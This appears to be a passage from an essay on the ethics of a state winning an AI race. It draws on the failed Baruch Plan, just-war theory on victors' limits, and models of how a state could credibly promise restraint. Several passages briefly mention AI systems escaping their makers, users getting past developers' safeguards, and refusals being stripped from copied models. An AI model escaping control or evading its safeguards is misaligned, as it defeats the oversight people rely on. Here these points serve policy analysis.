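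Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the order of the steps gave the United States a hidden veto of its own. The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, before the Americans had given up much. If Washington disliked what it learned, or simply changed its mind, it could stop there. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. But Barnard and colleagues, who came up with the idea of starting with raw materials, had a good reason for it, since nothing else in the plan would work without control of the uranium.

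Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite. All countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, and it would have had to rely on Soviet authorities to catch Soviet violations.

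The two sides then argued mainly about the veto, which was a mistake because, as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out, the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the other countries would be free to act against it, by war if necessary, whatever the Security Council's rules. Delegates applauded Baruch's speech, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that in private many of them called the clause on the veto "unrealistic". Baruch had told the public the clause was essential, so he could not easily drop it.

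At the end of December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet abstention doomed the plan, because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The talks continued until 1948, when the Soviet Union cast that veto.

### Why the talks failed

One explanation is that Stalin would never have agreed to anything. He had ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and his first experimental reactor began working a few days before the vote in New York. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's online collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have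 given up building a bomb.

Critics of the American government reply that it did not want an agreement either. Historians doubt that Baruch was ever strongly committed to one. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, as the Soviets were. Some historians think Baruch designed the plan so that the Soviets would refuse it.

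The failure to agree on controls also has a structural explanation that blames neither side. An inspection system open enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where the Soviet plants were, and American bombers might then have destroyed them. A system closed enough to be safe for the Soviets would have told the Americans too little. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, describes a related deadlock over sequence. Washington wanted working controls before it reduced its stockpile, and Moscow wanted a ban before it would discuss controls. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames governments' general reluctance to give up sovereignty. That reluctance was real, but it can't fully explain the failure, because Washington was ready, at least on paper, to put all uranium mining under a foreign authority.

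These explanations are compatible, and Zaidi and Dafoe think any of several causes would have been enough to prevent a treaty. They doubt that better diplomacy would have produced one, and think it would have taken much larger changes, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two rivals being equally strong from the start. This seems right, but it does not settle whether the Americans did what they should have done, because nobody in Washington could read Stalin's papers in 1946.

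### What else the monopolist did

While Baruch was offering to put atomic energy under international control, the American government was tightening its national control. On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. The act placed atomic energy under a civilian commission and forbade sharing secret atomic information with any other country.

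That included Britain, whose scientists had done important early work on the bomb before moving to the American project. In September 1944 Roosevelt had promised Churchill that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both countries agreed to end it. He did not consult the officials who ran the project, and Vannevar Bush, his chief scientific administrator, wrote to a colleague at the time that he was much disturbed (*Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944)). When Congress passed the act, few of its members knew of the promise. The law was meant to protect the American monopoly, but it helped make Britain a nuclear power. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

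General Groves was also buying up uranium. By December 1945 he claimed that a trust set up with the British controlled 97% of the world's output, and he kept this secret even from most of the people debating how long the monopoly would last. Six months later the United States proposed that an international body should own all uranium, without telling the other delegations about the trust's purchases.

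The stockpile grew slowly and then very quickly. Figures that the American government later declassified are:

| Year | American bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

The army and navy exploded two of the country's nine atomic bombs at Bikini, in the Pacific, in July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch's speech. The Soviet press asked why his plan would let the United States keep making bombs through most of the transition. The question was fair, since the 13 bombs the country had in 1947 could hardly have won a war, and a halt during the talks would have sacrificed little.

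American leaders tried to get diplomatic value from the bomb. At a conference in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes is said to have joked to his Soviet counterpart that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the stalling went on. He found the Soviets more stubborn afterward, and by December he was supporting international control. In 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman sent Britain B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, though these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. That summer he also refused to hand the bombs to the military, telling officials that the weapon killed women and children and that they could not treat it like an ordinary one.

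### Calls for an ultimatum

Some people wanted Washington to go much further and use force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe list generals, newspaper columnists and James Burnham among them. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military writer George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

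The list also includes Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. A member of the audience at one of his talks remembered him arguing that a far more destructive war was bound to come once the Soviets had the bomb, and that America could prevent it only by attacking first. Russell gave a milder account in 1959, when he told the BBC that he had wanted to press the Soviets into accepting Baruch's proposal. He had thought war might be necessary if they kept refusing, and added that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

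Russell was not a warmonger. He wanted the monopolist to use its power once, for everyone's good, so that nobody could misuse the technology afterwards. His argument is close to Aschenbrenner's proposal that the winner of the AI race should enforce safety rules on everyone else. But the war Russell confidently predicted did not happen. The United States and the Soviet Union were both nuclear powers for more than forty years and never fought each other directly. If Washington had taken his advice, it would have killed a very large number of Soviet citizens to prevent that war.

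The government publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. In August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in Boston that Americans should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and that they would be the first "aggressors for peace". The State Department said at once that this was not American policy. A few days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. On 1 September Truman said in a radio address that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. Matthews kept his job for a time and then became ambassador to Ireland.

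Truman deserves credit for his restraint, but there were also other reasons not to attack the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Americans were tired of war, that planners knew very little about where the Soviet plants were, and that the Red Army could have overrun Western Europe in response. Many officials also thought they had plenty of time. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would destroy perhaps a third of Soviet industry but would not by itself force a surrender.

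The United States had a monopoly on the bomb, but it could not have used the bomb to rule the Soviet Union without consequences it was unwilling to accept. The period is therefore weaker evidence than it looks about how a country with a decisive advantage would behave. Nobody knows what Truman's generals would have urged if the estimate had been that 133 bombs would make victory certain.

### What does a monopolist owe?

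Bohr, Franck's group and Stimson were tentatively working towards three duties, each of which needs limits: to disclose, to offer control on terms a rival could accept, and to refrain from coercion.

Other governments needed to know that the weapon existed, roughly what it could do, and enough of the science to judge whether a proposal for controlling it would work. They did not need instructions for building it, and the advocates of disclosure did not ask for that. Barnard and colleagues thought the United Nations could not begin its job without such information, and accepted that sharing it might shorten the monopoly by a year. The American record was inconsistent. The government told Stalin almost nothing before Hiroshima. Six days after the bombing, it published the Smyth Report, a long technical history of the project, which Groves supported partly to justify the cost. The Soviet secret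 police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. But the United States kept its uranium purchases secret, although other governments needed to know about them to judge the American offer.

The duty not to coerce is the clearest of the three, since threatening atomic attack to change how another country governs itself is the kind of domination smaller states fear. It is harder to say whether this duty forbids all threats. The American bomb also protected Western Europe from a far larger Soviet army, and West Europeans were mostly glad of it. A threat to retaliate against an invasion leaves the other side free to do anything except invade, while an ultimatum to accept a treaty demands that it do one particular thing.

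Baruch could say that the United States had offered to give up the most powerful weapon ever made, that ten of the twelve governments on the commission had voted for the plan, and that the Soviets had refused. Few dominant powers have offered as much. He could add that a democracy can only offer what its legislature will ratify, and that the Senate would never have accepted a gentler plan. That is probably true, but it does more to explain the terms to Americans than to justify them to other countries.

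The duty is to get the weapon under control, and a country doesn't fulfill it just by making an offer that it expects its rival to refuse, mainly so that the rival takes the blame. A reasonable test is whether the country would accept the same terms if the positions were reversed. Suppose that in 1946 only the Soviet Union had bombs, and it proposed that international geologists survey American uranium while its own factories kept building bombs, which it would scrap once it was satisfied that the system worked. Suppose also that its allies held most of the votes on the body that decided on punishments. The Senate would have rejected those terms, so the American plan fails the test. Gromyko's plan fails it too, because Stalin would not have destroyed his only bombs in exchange for a promise that American courts would punish American cheats.

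Both offers were unfair, but the Americans had more room to improve theirs because they were the ones with something to give up, and some concessions would have sacrificed little. They could have stopped making bombs while the talks lasted, although Stimson had proposed a halt only if the Soviets and the British agreed to one too. They could have dropped the argument over the veto, which their own experts thought pointless. They could have told the commission about the uranium. If Stalin had cheated or refused, the United States would still have had its plants and scientists, and would have lost perhaps a year of its lead.

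The monopolist has a duty to make the best offer it can without leaving itself or the people it protects at the rival's mercy, and it would be too much to ask for more. With the Red Army in the middle of Europe, a country that gave up its bombs at once in return for a promise would have risked the safety of Belgians and Danes as well as its own. The likelihood of refusal does not cancel the duty, because in 1946 the United States could only guess that Stalin would refuse, and other governments would have learned much more about him from a refusal of fair terms than they did from his refusal of Baruch's.

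### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single historical episode proves little, and that nuclear technology is a poor analogy for AI in several respects. Some similarities do hold. In both cases, people recognised early that the technology might be extremely useful and extremely dangerous, and rival governments started competing before anyone understood it. American officials who were sure of their lead saw no hurry to negotiate, and Trump's remark that a country in the lead doesn't open up to others comes from the same confidence. Secrecy gave great influence to the few who controlled the information, above all Groves, who could win an argument by saying that his opponents didn't know the facts.

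The differences between the atomic bomb and AI mostly make international control of AI harder. In 1946 the American government owned the plants and the bombs, so it could have handed them over by treaty. Private companies own the most advanced AI systems, and Washington would first have to take over or regulate those systems against the wishes of some of the richest firms in the world. But companies sell AI to customers in most countries, and Chinese companies give much of theirs away, so outsiders already share some of the benefits, whereas only a few governments ever got to use the Manhattan Project's plants.

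The second difference is that an AI model is easier to copy. The Smyth Report helped the Soviets, but they still had to build reactors and factories on an enormous scale. A trained AI model is a computer file, so someone who steals it has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it. Barnard and colleagues wanted a balance in which several countries had plants and each could build a weapon in about a year if the system broke down. Giving several countries a copy of a dangerous AI system would give them the weapon itself.

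Verification depends on finding something as scarce as uranium. Barnard and colleagues said that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, since few factories can make them. But ordinary businesses already use millions of them, and verification will get harder if better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous system needs. Barnard and colleagues' basic idea still seems usable for the largest projects. If only an international body may train systems above a certain size, any other project of that size is a warning, and nobody has to prove what its owners want. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would similarly limit training. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post on what the Baruch Plan might teach people worried about superintelligence,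 suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Nuclear control developed roughly that way after the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957.

Zaidi and Dafoe also observe that once a country can be sure of retaliating, more nuclear weapons add little to its security. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. If there isn't one, two rivals would find it harder to agree on how much is enough. The negotiators of 1946 had also seen photographs of Hiroshima. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, and one must hope that governments will not need such a disaster before they reach an agreement.

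Baruch could wait because the American monopoly seemed secure and the United States would still have its bombs if the talks failed. An American president negotiating over AI has only a lead, which is less than a year by most measures, so he has less to offer than Truman did and much less time to offer it.

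## What limits remain on a state that wins?

A state with a decisive strategic advantage in AI would have to decide what terms were fair for the whole world. Truman never had to make that decision about the Soviet Union because he never had enough bombs to dictate terms to it. The nearest guide is *jus post bellum*, the part of just war theory about what victors may do. Its writers had armies and peace treaties in mind, and some of their rules make little sense without a war.

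### What a victor may take

The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria lectured on the subject in 1539, while Spain was conquering the Americas. His case resembles the AI race more than most do, because the Spanish had weapons that the peoples of Mexico and Peru could not match, and those peoples had done Spain no harm. He had already rejected several excuses for taking their land, including their refusal to become Christians. *The Second Relectio* adds that enlarging an empire is not a just cause for war and that the only just cause is a wrong suffered.

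Vitoria holds that a state that wins a just war may keep enemy land or demand payment for three purposes: compensation, security and punishment in proportion to the offence. It must give back the rest. If French raiders steal Spanish flocks, Spain may not take the whole of France. The victor may depose an enemy ruler only for grave wrongs, or if it cannot be safe otherwise. It should act as a judge between the two states, not as an accuser. *Francisco De Vitoria’s Jus Post Bellum and the Principle of Punitive Justice* argues that readers have turned Vitoria's account into a theory of punishment and neglected his idea that all peoples form one community.

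Grotius took a similar view in *On Moderation in Acquiring Dominion*, a chapter of his 1625 book on war and peace. He allowed a victor to rule a conquered people only as far as necessary to recover its losses and gain "security against future evils". He thought the victor could often leave the defeated state in place and station a garrison there, or limit its ships and troops.

Kant went further in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, arguing that no war between states can be a punishment, because only a superior can punish and states are equals. The victor may not even charge the loser for the cost of the war, because it would have to declare the loser's cause unjust, and it has no standing to do that. The defeated people keep their political liberty, and the victor may not turn their country into a colony. Kant also held that a state defending its rights may not acquire so much power that it threatens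 other states.

Orend's list of limits on a victor is the best-known modern one, and Bass summarises an early version in *Jus Post Bellum* (2004). In that version, the victor should stop once it has largely achieved its aims, take no revenge, work with a legitimate local authority that respects human rights, avoid collective punishment and keep its terms proportionate. In *Justice after War* (2002), Orend also argues that a just war should leave the victims' rights more secure than they were before. He rejects the old view that it should simply restore the prewar situation, since that situation led to the war.

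Drawing on Grotius, the American philosopher Larry May argues in *After War Ends* (2012) that victors should often take less than they are due, a virtue he calls by the Greek name *meionexia*. The usual reason is that the defeated are more likely to accept a mild peace. Another is that victors assess their own claims, so they probably overestimate what they are due.

Bass is mostly concerned with politics. He argues that a victor may not install a puppet government or profit from reconstruction, and he criticises George W. Bush for reserving contracts in Iraq for countries that had joined the war. But he thinks victors have a duty to rebuild a genocidal state, because a regime that tries to exterminate people has lost its claim to recognition. Walzer allowed such rebuilding in Nazi Germany but not in Japan. In a 2004 essay about Iraq, he added that even an unjust war could lead to a just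 occupation, depending on whether the occupier was handing power to local people and who received the benefits.

The settlements after the two world wars show how much the form of a restriction can matter. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and described this as a first step towards general disarmament. The victors never took the next step, and Hitler used the inequality as his reason for leaving the disarmament talks in 1933. After 1945 the Allies imposed much more, occupying the whole country and replacing its government. Yet West Germany received American aid, regained most of its sovereignty in 1955 and put its coal and steel under the same authority as France's.

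The claim that harshness failed and generosity worked is too simple. Bass reports that historians increasingly doubt that reparations destroyed German democracy after 1918. The Western powers were also generous after 1945 partly because they wanted Germany's help against the Soviet Union, and a state that had won the AI race would have no such rival.

### No war, no aggressor

An AI race could end without fighting, in which case the rules on returning prisoners and rebuilding cities would not be needed. The limits on what a victor may take would still apply, and more strictly. If a country that has lost thousands of soldiers to an invader may not annex the invader's land, a country that built better AI first has even less claim to its rival's land.

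The race might also end without a surrender. A peace treaty, however harsh, has a date and a text, but AI dominance could arrive gradually, as other governments found that their networks were no longer secure and began asking Washington before doing anything important. Nobody could then say when the aftermath had begun or when temporary measures should end.

The lack of an aggressor matters most, because it removes the usual ground for imposing terms on the loser. Compensation and punishment assume that the loser did something wrong. Even Vitoria's third purpose, security, concerns an enemy that has already done harm. If China raced because it feared American domination, it did the same thing as the United States, for the same reason.

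Vitoria argues that enlarging an empire cannot be a just cause for war, because both sides could then have a just cause at the same time. Both would be innocent, and neither could lawfully kill the other. Both sides can also fear domination, so an advocate of racing who relies on that fear must treat the loser as innocent. Even if rulers fought an unjust war, Vitoria says that when they did so in good faith, after careful examination and on the advice of "learned and upright men", the victor may recover its losses from them but may not punish them.

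An advocate could reply that China would be an aggressor if it were planning conquest. That might justify terms aimed at the plan, though the evidence that China has one is disputed. It would not justify imposing anything on Indonesia or Brazil, which would be just as much in the winner's power. Vitoria forbids an army to plunder foreigners it finds on enemy soil, since they are not enemies. The rules of victory otherwise barely cover neutrals, presumably because few victors have been able to impose terms on all of them.

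In *Scepticism about Jus Post Bellum*, Lazar has doubts about the whole field of justice after war. He points out that its theorists usually assume that one side was in the right and won. He thinks the priority after a war should be to relieve suffering and prevent the next conflict, whoever was at fault, and that all countries share this duty. His approach suits the end of an AI race better than theirs because it doesn't assume that one side was the aggressor.

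But Lazar also thinks that people have more freedom to weigh consequences after a war than during one, because the rights then at stake are mainly rights to compensation, which are weaker than the right to life. This reasoning seems wrong for a state that wins the AI race. The rights at stake would include every other country's independence, and if the winner could trade them against the benefits it expected to bring, it could justify almost anything.

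Past victors also had selfish reasons for restraint. Bass notes that states accept a duty to release prisoners partly because they want their own soldiers back. Grotius repeats a Roman historian's remark that conquests are easier to make than to keep. A state that could not lose would have neither reason. Vitoria told princes to remember that they would answer to God, which may be the only one of these reasons that still applies when nobody on earth can object. The duties would remain, but a winner could ignore them with impunity unless it had somehow bound itself beforehand.

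Ending AI dominance would also differ from ending an occupation. Bass wants occupations to be as short as possible, and an occupier can end one by withdrawing its army. A state with a decisive AI advantage would not need to station troops abroad, so it would have none to withdraw. It could end other countries' subjection only by giving up its monopoly, either by helping them defend themselves or by putting its most powerful systems under joint control.

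### When the permission ends

The argument for racing is that a state may do whatever is necessary to avoid being dominated. If the argument succeeds, it permits the state to stop a rival's bid for a monopoly, but only while that danger lasts. Bass gives the example of prisoners of war. An army may capture enemy soldiers and hold them during the war, but once the fighting stops and nobody expects it to resume, they are simply citizens of another country and must be released.

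While the danger lasted, a winner could reasonably insist on inspecting its rival's largest data centres and impose a temporary cap on the size of new AI systems. Rawls similarly let victors restrict a defeated country's foreign policy for a time. But the other things conquerors have usually wanted are much harder to justify by a fear of being dominated.

Annexation would not make the winner any safer from a rival's AI, because inspectors can monitor the rival's chip factories without it.

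A winning state has no basis for demanding tribute if nobody did wrong, but it could collect a modern form of tribute by forbidding everyone else to build advanced AI and then selling them its own. An ordinary company may charge what its customers will pay because they can go elsewhere. If the winner has removed every alternative by force, its price is closer to a tax that its customers never voted for. The winner could avoid this by selling at cost or letting an independent body set the price.

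Forced regime change is the hardest to rule out, because Vitoria allows it when a state cannot otherwise be safe. But a state with a decisive advantage would not need to overthrow the Chinese government to be safe. Even if the Chinese Communist Party would always try again, as an advocate of regime change might argue, the winning state could stop a second attempt as it had stopped the first.

An American winner might appeal to Bass's exception for genocidal states instead. In January 2021 the US government declared that China was committing genocide against the Uyghurs, a judgment that many other governments do not share. If the declaration is right, Bass's argument might seem to oblige the winner to remake the Chinese state. But Bass was writing about victors who had already fought a just war, and he wanted other governments to take part so that nobody could mistake reconstruction for conquest.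 He also said the aim was to create a non-genocidal society, "not to create a perfect one". That limited aim might support an international demand, backed by pressure, to free the Uyghur detainees. The justification for either course would be the persecution, regardless of who won the race.

Bass also describes a permission that did end. In 1860 the European powers sent a mainly French force to Syria, then part of the Ottoman Empire, after massacres of Christians. Napoleon III had to declare publicly that the force would seek no territory, exclusive influence or special trading rights. When the French wanted to stay beyond their deadline of February 1861, they had to call an international conference, which gave them three more months, and then they left. By contrast, Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, promised many times to leave, and withdrew its last garrison in 1956.

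An AI winner could follow the Syrian example by giving every restriction an expiry date that only other countries could extend. To keep a restriction, the winner would then have to persuade the people subject to it that the danger remained, which would be much harder than persuading its own security officials.

### Must the winner stay in control?

The best objection to any expiry date is that the danger never really ends. If China's bid failed, another country could try ten years later, in secret and with better algorithms. The objection has moral force because, as Grotius argues, a government may give up money or land out of moderation, but it is cruel to its own people if it relaxes too far towards a defeated enemy. May's advice to take less than one's due seems sound for gains, but much less obviously so for safety.

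This argument has two versions that are easy to confuse. The winner keeps control either to prevent anyone from ever dominating it or to prevent anyone from building a system that endangers everybody.

In the first version, the original emergency continues. Any country that grew strong enough to defend itself against the winner would count as a threat, so the winner could be safe only if every other country remained too weak to do so. Vitoria's lecture shows where this can lead. In a war between Christians, he wanted the victor to spare defeated soldiers who had fought in good faith and to return most of the land. But he thought that war with pagans, among whom he counted Muslims, was perpetual and that no just peace with unbelievers was possible. So he allowed Christians to enslave Muslim women and children, and sometimes to kill all the men who had been at fault and could still fight. He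 applied the same principles in both cases but reached opposite results because he believed the danger from unbelievers would never end.

The argument for racing also counts against permanent control, which would put every other country in the position that American advocates of racing fear and give it a lasting reason to sabotage the winner. An advocate could reply that American control would be mild enough that no country would face an emergency. But she would then have to explain what would keep it mild and who would check it, and a power that others can check falls short of the control she was defending.

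The second version is more serious because the people being controlled would benefit too. Indonesians have as much reason as Americans to want nobody to build an AI system that could escape its makers. Three conditions would have to hold for this to be a new emergency rather than the old one renamed. The danger would have to threaten the restricted countries as well as the winner. The winner would have to obey the same limits, so it could not ban large AI systems abroad while building larger ones at home. Germany objected to a similar double standard in the Treaty of Versailles. Finally, someone other than the winner would have to decide whether the danger persisted.

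A winner that met these conditions would be more of a caretaker than a ruler. Lazar imagines four people on a beach who see a child drowning. The strongest swimmer goes in, and when she is exhausted, the others must wade out to help her finish the rescue. Similarly, he thinks a state that justifiably intervenes abroad acts for the whole international community, which should therefore share the burden. If the winner of an AI race acts for the world, the world should also be able to replace it.

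Handing control to others at once might still be reckless, because a new international body could be slow, leak secrets, or fall under the influence of one member. A winner may therefore be justified in keeping control for a while, depending on its reasons. A lack of trained inspectors is a temporary problem, and outsiders can check whether it has been solved. The risk that somebody might try again one day is permanent, so it could be used to justify keeping control indefinitely.

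Permanent control by the winner also carries risk, and the winner has to count that risk when comparing permanent control with a joint body. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner's government has a 1% chance each year of becoming tyrannical and using its power to rule everyone else. The chance of this happening is about 39% over 50 years and 63% over a century. If a joint body had a 0.5% chance each year of letting a dangerous project through, its chance of doing so at least once would be about 22% over 50 years and 39% over a century. If the joint body's annual risk were instead twice the winner's, permanent control would be the less risky option.

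### What does the winner owe the people it put at risk?

Someone who does a justified thing may still owe compensation for the harm it causes. In Lazar's example, a person breaks into a log cabin to escape freezing and burns the owner's furniture. She did nothing wrong overall, but she owes the owner compensation. So even if racing was justified, the winner would owe something to those it harmed, such as the families of technicians killed by sabotage, or a hospital that an escaped AI system had disabled. The winner should not decide these claims itself. Lazar objects to letting victors collect compensation because they would be both judge and beneficiary, and a winner judging claims against itself would have a similar conflict of interest.

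Most people, though, would have suffered only a risk. If the gamble succeeded, they would have no visible loss, and compensating them for the risk itself would be impossible. Suppose racing had added a one in a hundred chance of death for each of the world's 8 billion people, and the winner paid each of them $5,000. That is about a twentieth of what American regulators' usual figures would imply for an American, but the total would be $40 trillion, roughly a third of the world's annual output. Lazar similarly argues that full compensation after a war would cripple even the side that fought justly.

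The winner's gain is a better basis for the claim. If a trustee bets a family's savings without permission and wins, the family has lost nothing, but the trustee may not keep the winnings, because he staked their money. A state that won the AI race would have staked other people's lives without asking them, so they would have a claim on what it won. The comparison is imperfect because the state would also have risked its own citizens and done the work, so other people would have a claim to only a share of the benefits.

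Aschenbrenner suggests using the share to reward countries for accepting limits, and Amodei suggests using it to reward them for supporting the winning coalition. If the share is owed, the winner can't do either. Under the trustee's rule, a country that had opposed the race would have the same claim as one that had supported it. The winner could still attach safety conditions, such as restricting access to a system that can design viruses.

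Lazar worries that compensation after a war goes to the wrong people. A landowner whose estate is ruined has lost more money than a slum-dweller who has lost his only room, but the slum-dweller needs help more. This conflict between loss and need would mostly disappear after an AI race, because rich and poor would have run about the same risk of dying. Their claims would be about equal, so the winner could help the poorest first without wronging anyone else.

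The form of the benefits also matters. Once a country has the formula for a medicine or the design of a better battery, nobody can take it back. But the winner can switch off access to an AI system on its computers, and a country whose hospitals relied on that system would be more dependent than before. The winner could not safely give everyone copies of its most dangerous systems, so sharing alone would not free other countries from its power, and they would also need a say in how it ran those systems.

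The winner might object to paying so much when every country benefits from a safer world. In the case of the Iraq war, Bass replies that a state takes on more of the cost of putting things right if it chooses to fight a war that is not clearly in self-defence, and that its conduct afterwards must be impeccable if it has not convinced the world of its cause. The same would largely apply to a state that had raced to superintelligence over other countries' objections.

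## Can a state bind itself before it wins?

A state that expects to win the AI race has a selfish reason to promise moderation, because a rival that expects to survive its victory has less reason to sabotage the project or start a war over it. But the state would have to keep the promise only after winning, when it no longer needs anyone's good will.

English kings once had similar trouble borrowing money. Nobody could make them repay, so lenders charged high interest or refused. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament took control of taxes and spending, and the government's debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. Economic historians dispute how much of this the new constitution explains, but giving up power over money seems to have made the crown's promises easier to believe. It also helped that many of the lenders had friends in Parliament, an advantage that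 China and Indonesia lack in Congress.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make a believable promise of restraint in AI. By "restraint" they mean showing that it would not threaten another country's survival even if powerful AI made this easy. A winner owes much more than that, since a country could survive and still have to pay whatever the winner charged for AI. But a state that can't make even this promise credible is unlikely to make larger ones credible.

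### Why a rival would doubt the promise

One obstacle is that the gains from dominance may far exceed any penalty a state accepts in advance. A trillion-dollar fine would hurt the United States today, but it might matter little if AI had made the country's economy many times larger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

The other obstacle, which they call the type shift problem, is that a state's aims change. New leaders replace old ones, and the same leaders may want more once they can get away with taking it. In 2003, for example, Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in return for better relations with the United States and Britain. Eight years later both countries, under different leaders, bombed his forces in support of a rebellion, and rebels killed him. The United Nations had authorised the bombing, which began as an effort to protect civilians, but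 North Korea's government quickly cited it as a reason to keep its own weapons.

In Patell and Guest's model, even a small doubt about whether a government will stay restrained can cause a war. The rival holds back only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no greater than the harm of a preventive war divided by the harm of defeat. If defeat would be ten times as bad as the war, any chance above 10% makes attacking worthwhile. If defeat would be only twice as bad, as it might be between nuclear powers, the limit is 50%.

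This calculation assumes that nothing restrains a government that has turned aggressive. Elsewhere in the same model, a large enough penalty restrains even aggressive governments. A penalty reliably bigger than the prize would therefore solve both problems, but one that big is hard to find.

### Showing good intentions and removing the option

A state can try to show that it doesn't want to trample anyone, or it can change its own situation so that trampling would be costly or impossible. Showing good intentions is harder than it sounds because any government can claim to have them. Political scientists therefore look for costly signals, which are actions that a state with bad intentions would find too expensive to copy. Patell and Guest use four kinds of cost:

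| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Would it stop an aggressive winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise that would disgrace leaders who broke it | Only if the penalty exceeds the gains |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on research into making AI follow rules | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | The yearly cost of a monitoring office | No |
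| Reducible | Now, with a refund for good behaviour | A deposit in a neutral country | Only if the deposit exceeds the gains |

Sunk and instalment costs are poor signals of restraint because an aggressive government would accept any such cost that a restrained one would. Suppose that a preventive war would do a state 10 units of harm, and that dominance is worth 100 units to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. The aggressive government would accept up to 110, because it would avoid the war and gain dominance as well.

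A penalty for misbehaviour would instead deter an aggressive government. If trampling others brought a penalty of 120, the government would lose 20 overall by doing it. The rival still couldn't tell which kind of government it faced, but it wouldn't need to. Patell and Guest find one case in which the penalty would also reveal intentions, because an aggressive government that feared losing its lead more than it feared a war might refuse to accept the penalty.

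The main penalty for breaking a public promise is disgrace. American voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the country seems to gain. Foreign governments normally punish a liar by refusing to deal with him again, which matters little to a state that no longer needs them. Disgrace might still deter leaders who would rather be admired for curing diseases than hated as tyrants, but Patell and Guest doubt that this is enough.

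A foreclosure guarantee removes the state's option to trample others. The state might build AI that lacks the abilities needed to do so, or that refuses to use them whatever its operator asks. A rival that was certain the guarantee worked would not have to care who became the state's president.

Nobody knows how to build an AI system that is guaranteed to refuse to help make weapons. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers meant to prevent, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply remove its refusals. The rival would also have to be sure that the state had no secret system elsewhere. Even a system that kept to its restrictions could help invent a material or engine that people later used in a weapon. Each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same guarantee, which would make it harder for people to correct a mistake in the system's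 goals.

### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. Diplomacy is the easiest, though a state gives up nothing by making private assurances. It mainly lets each side find out whether the other believes its promises, and repeat those promises whenever leaders change. A record of keeping promises also helps, and the United States damaged its own by attacking Iran during negotiations.

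Developers write documents, often called model specifications, that describe how their AI systems should behave. The government could have developers include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. A later government could delete the rule, but if deleting it required a public procedure, other countries would get a warning, and officials who wanted to ignore the rule would have to explain themselves to colleagues.

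Limits built into chips would be harder to delete. One proposal would have the hardware enforce rules about which AI systems may run on it, but its designers thought the technology might take several years to develop. It also would not solve the problem of inventions, because a system that cannot plan a cyberattack may still be an excellent engineer.

The government could also appoint commanders and officials with a record of caring about other states' sovereignty, and restrict access to AI systems that lack the usual safeguards. These steps depend on the people in office, so a new administration could reverse them quickly. Patell and Guest also propose changing the rules for Special Access Programs, which cover the Pentagon's most secret weapons. The defense secretary can waive normal reporting, so that only a handful of senior members of Congress learn about a program. Congress could forbid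 such waivers for weapons that AI helped to design. But such a law might convince Beijing that Washington was about to acquire secret AI weapons.

Giving Congress more control over war could do more, because a president would then need its approval before exploiting an advantage. Current law requires the president to report the use of force within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. Administrations have avoided these limits, for instance by arguing that the bombing of Libya did not count as "hostilities". A reform would also need wording that covers short strikes. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations expected to last more than a week, but an AI-enabled strike might last a few hours and involve no soldiers. Covert action is a bigger gap, since a president can keep it from most members of the intelligence committees indefinitely by renewing a notice every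 180 days.

Congress is still a weak protection for foreigners. It can make a reckless attack less likely, but if most Americans wanted to exploit the advantage, Congress probably would too.

### Deposits and automatic penalties

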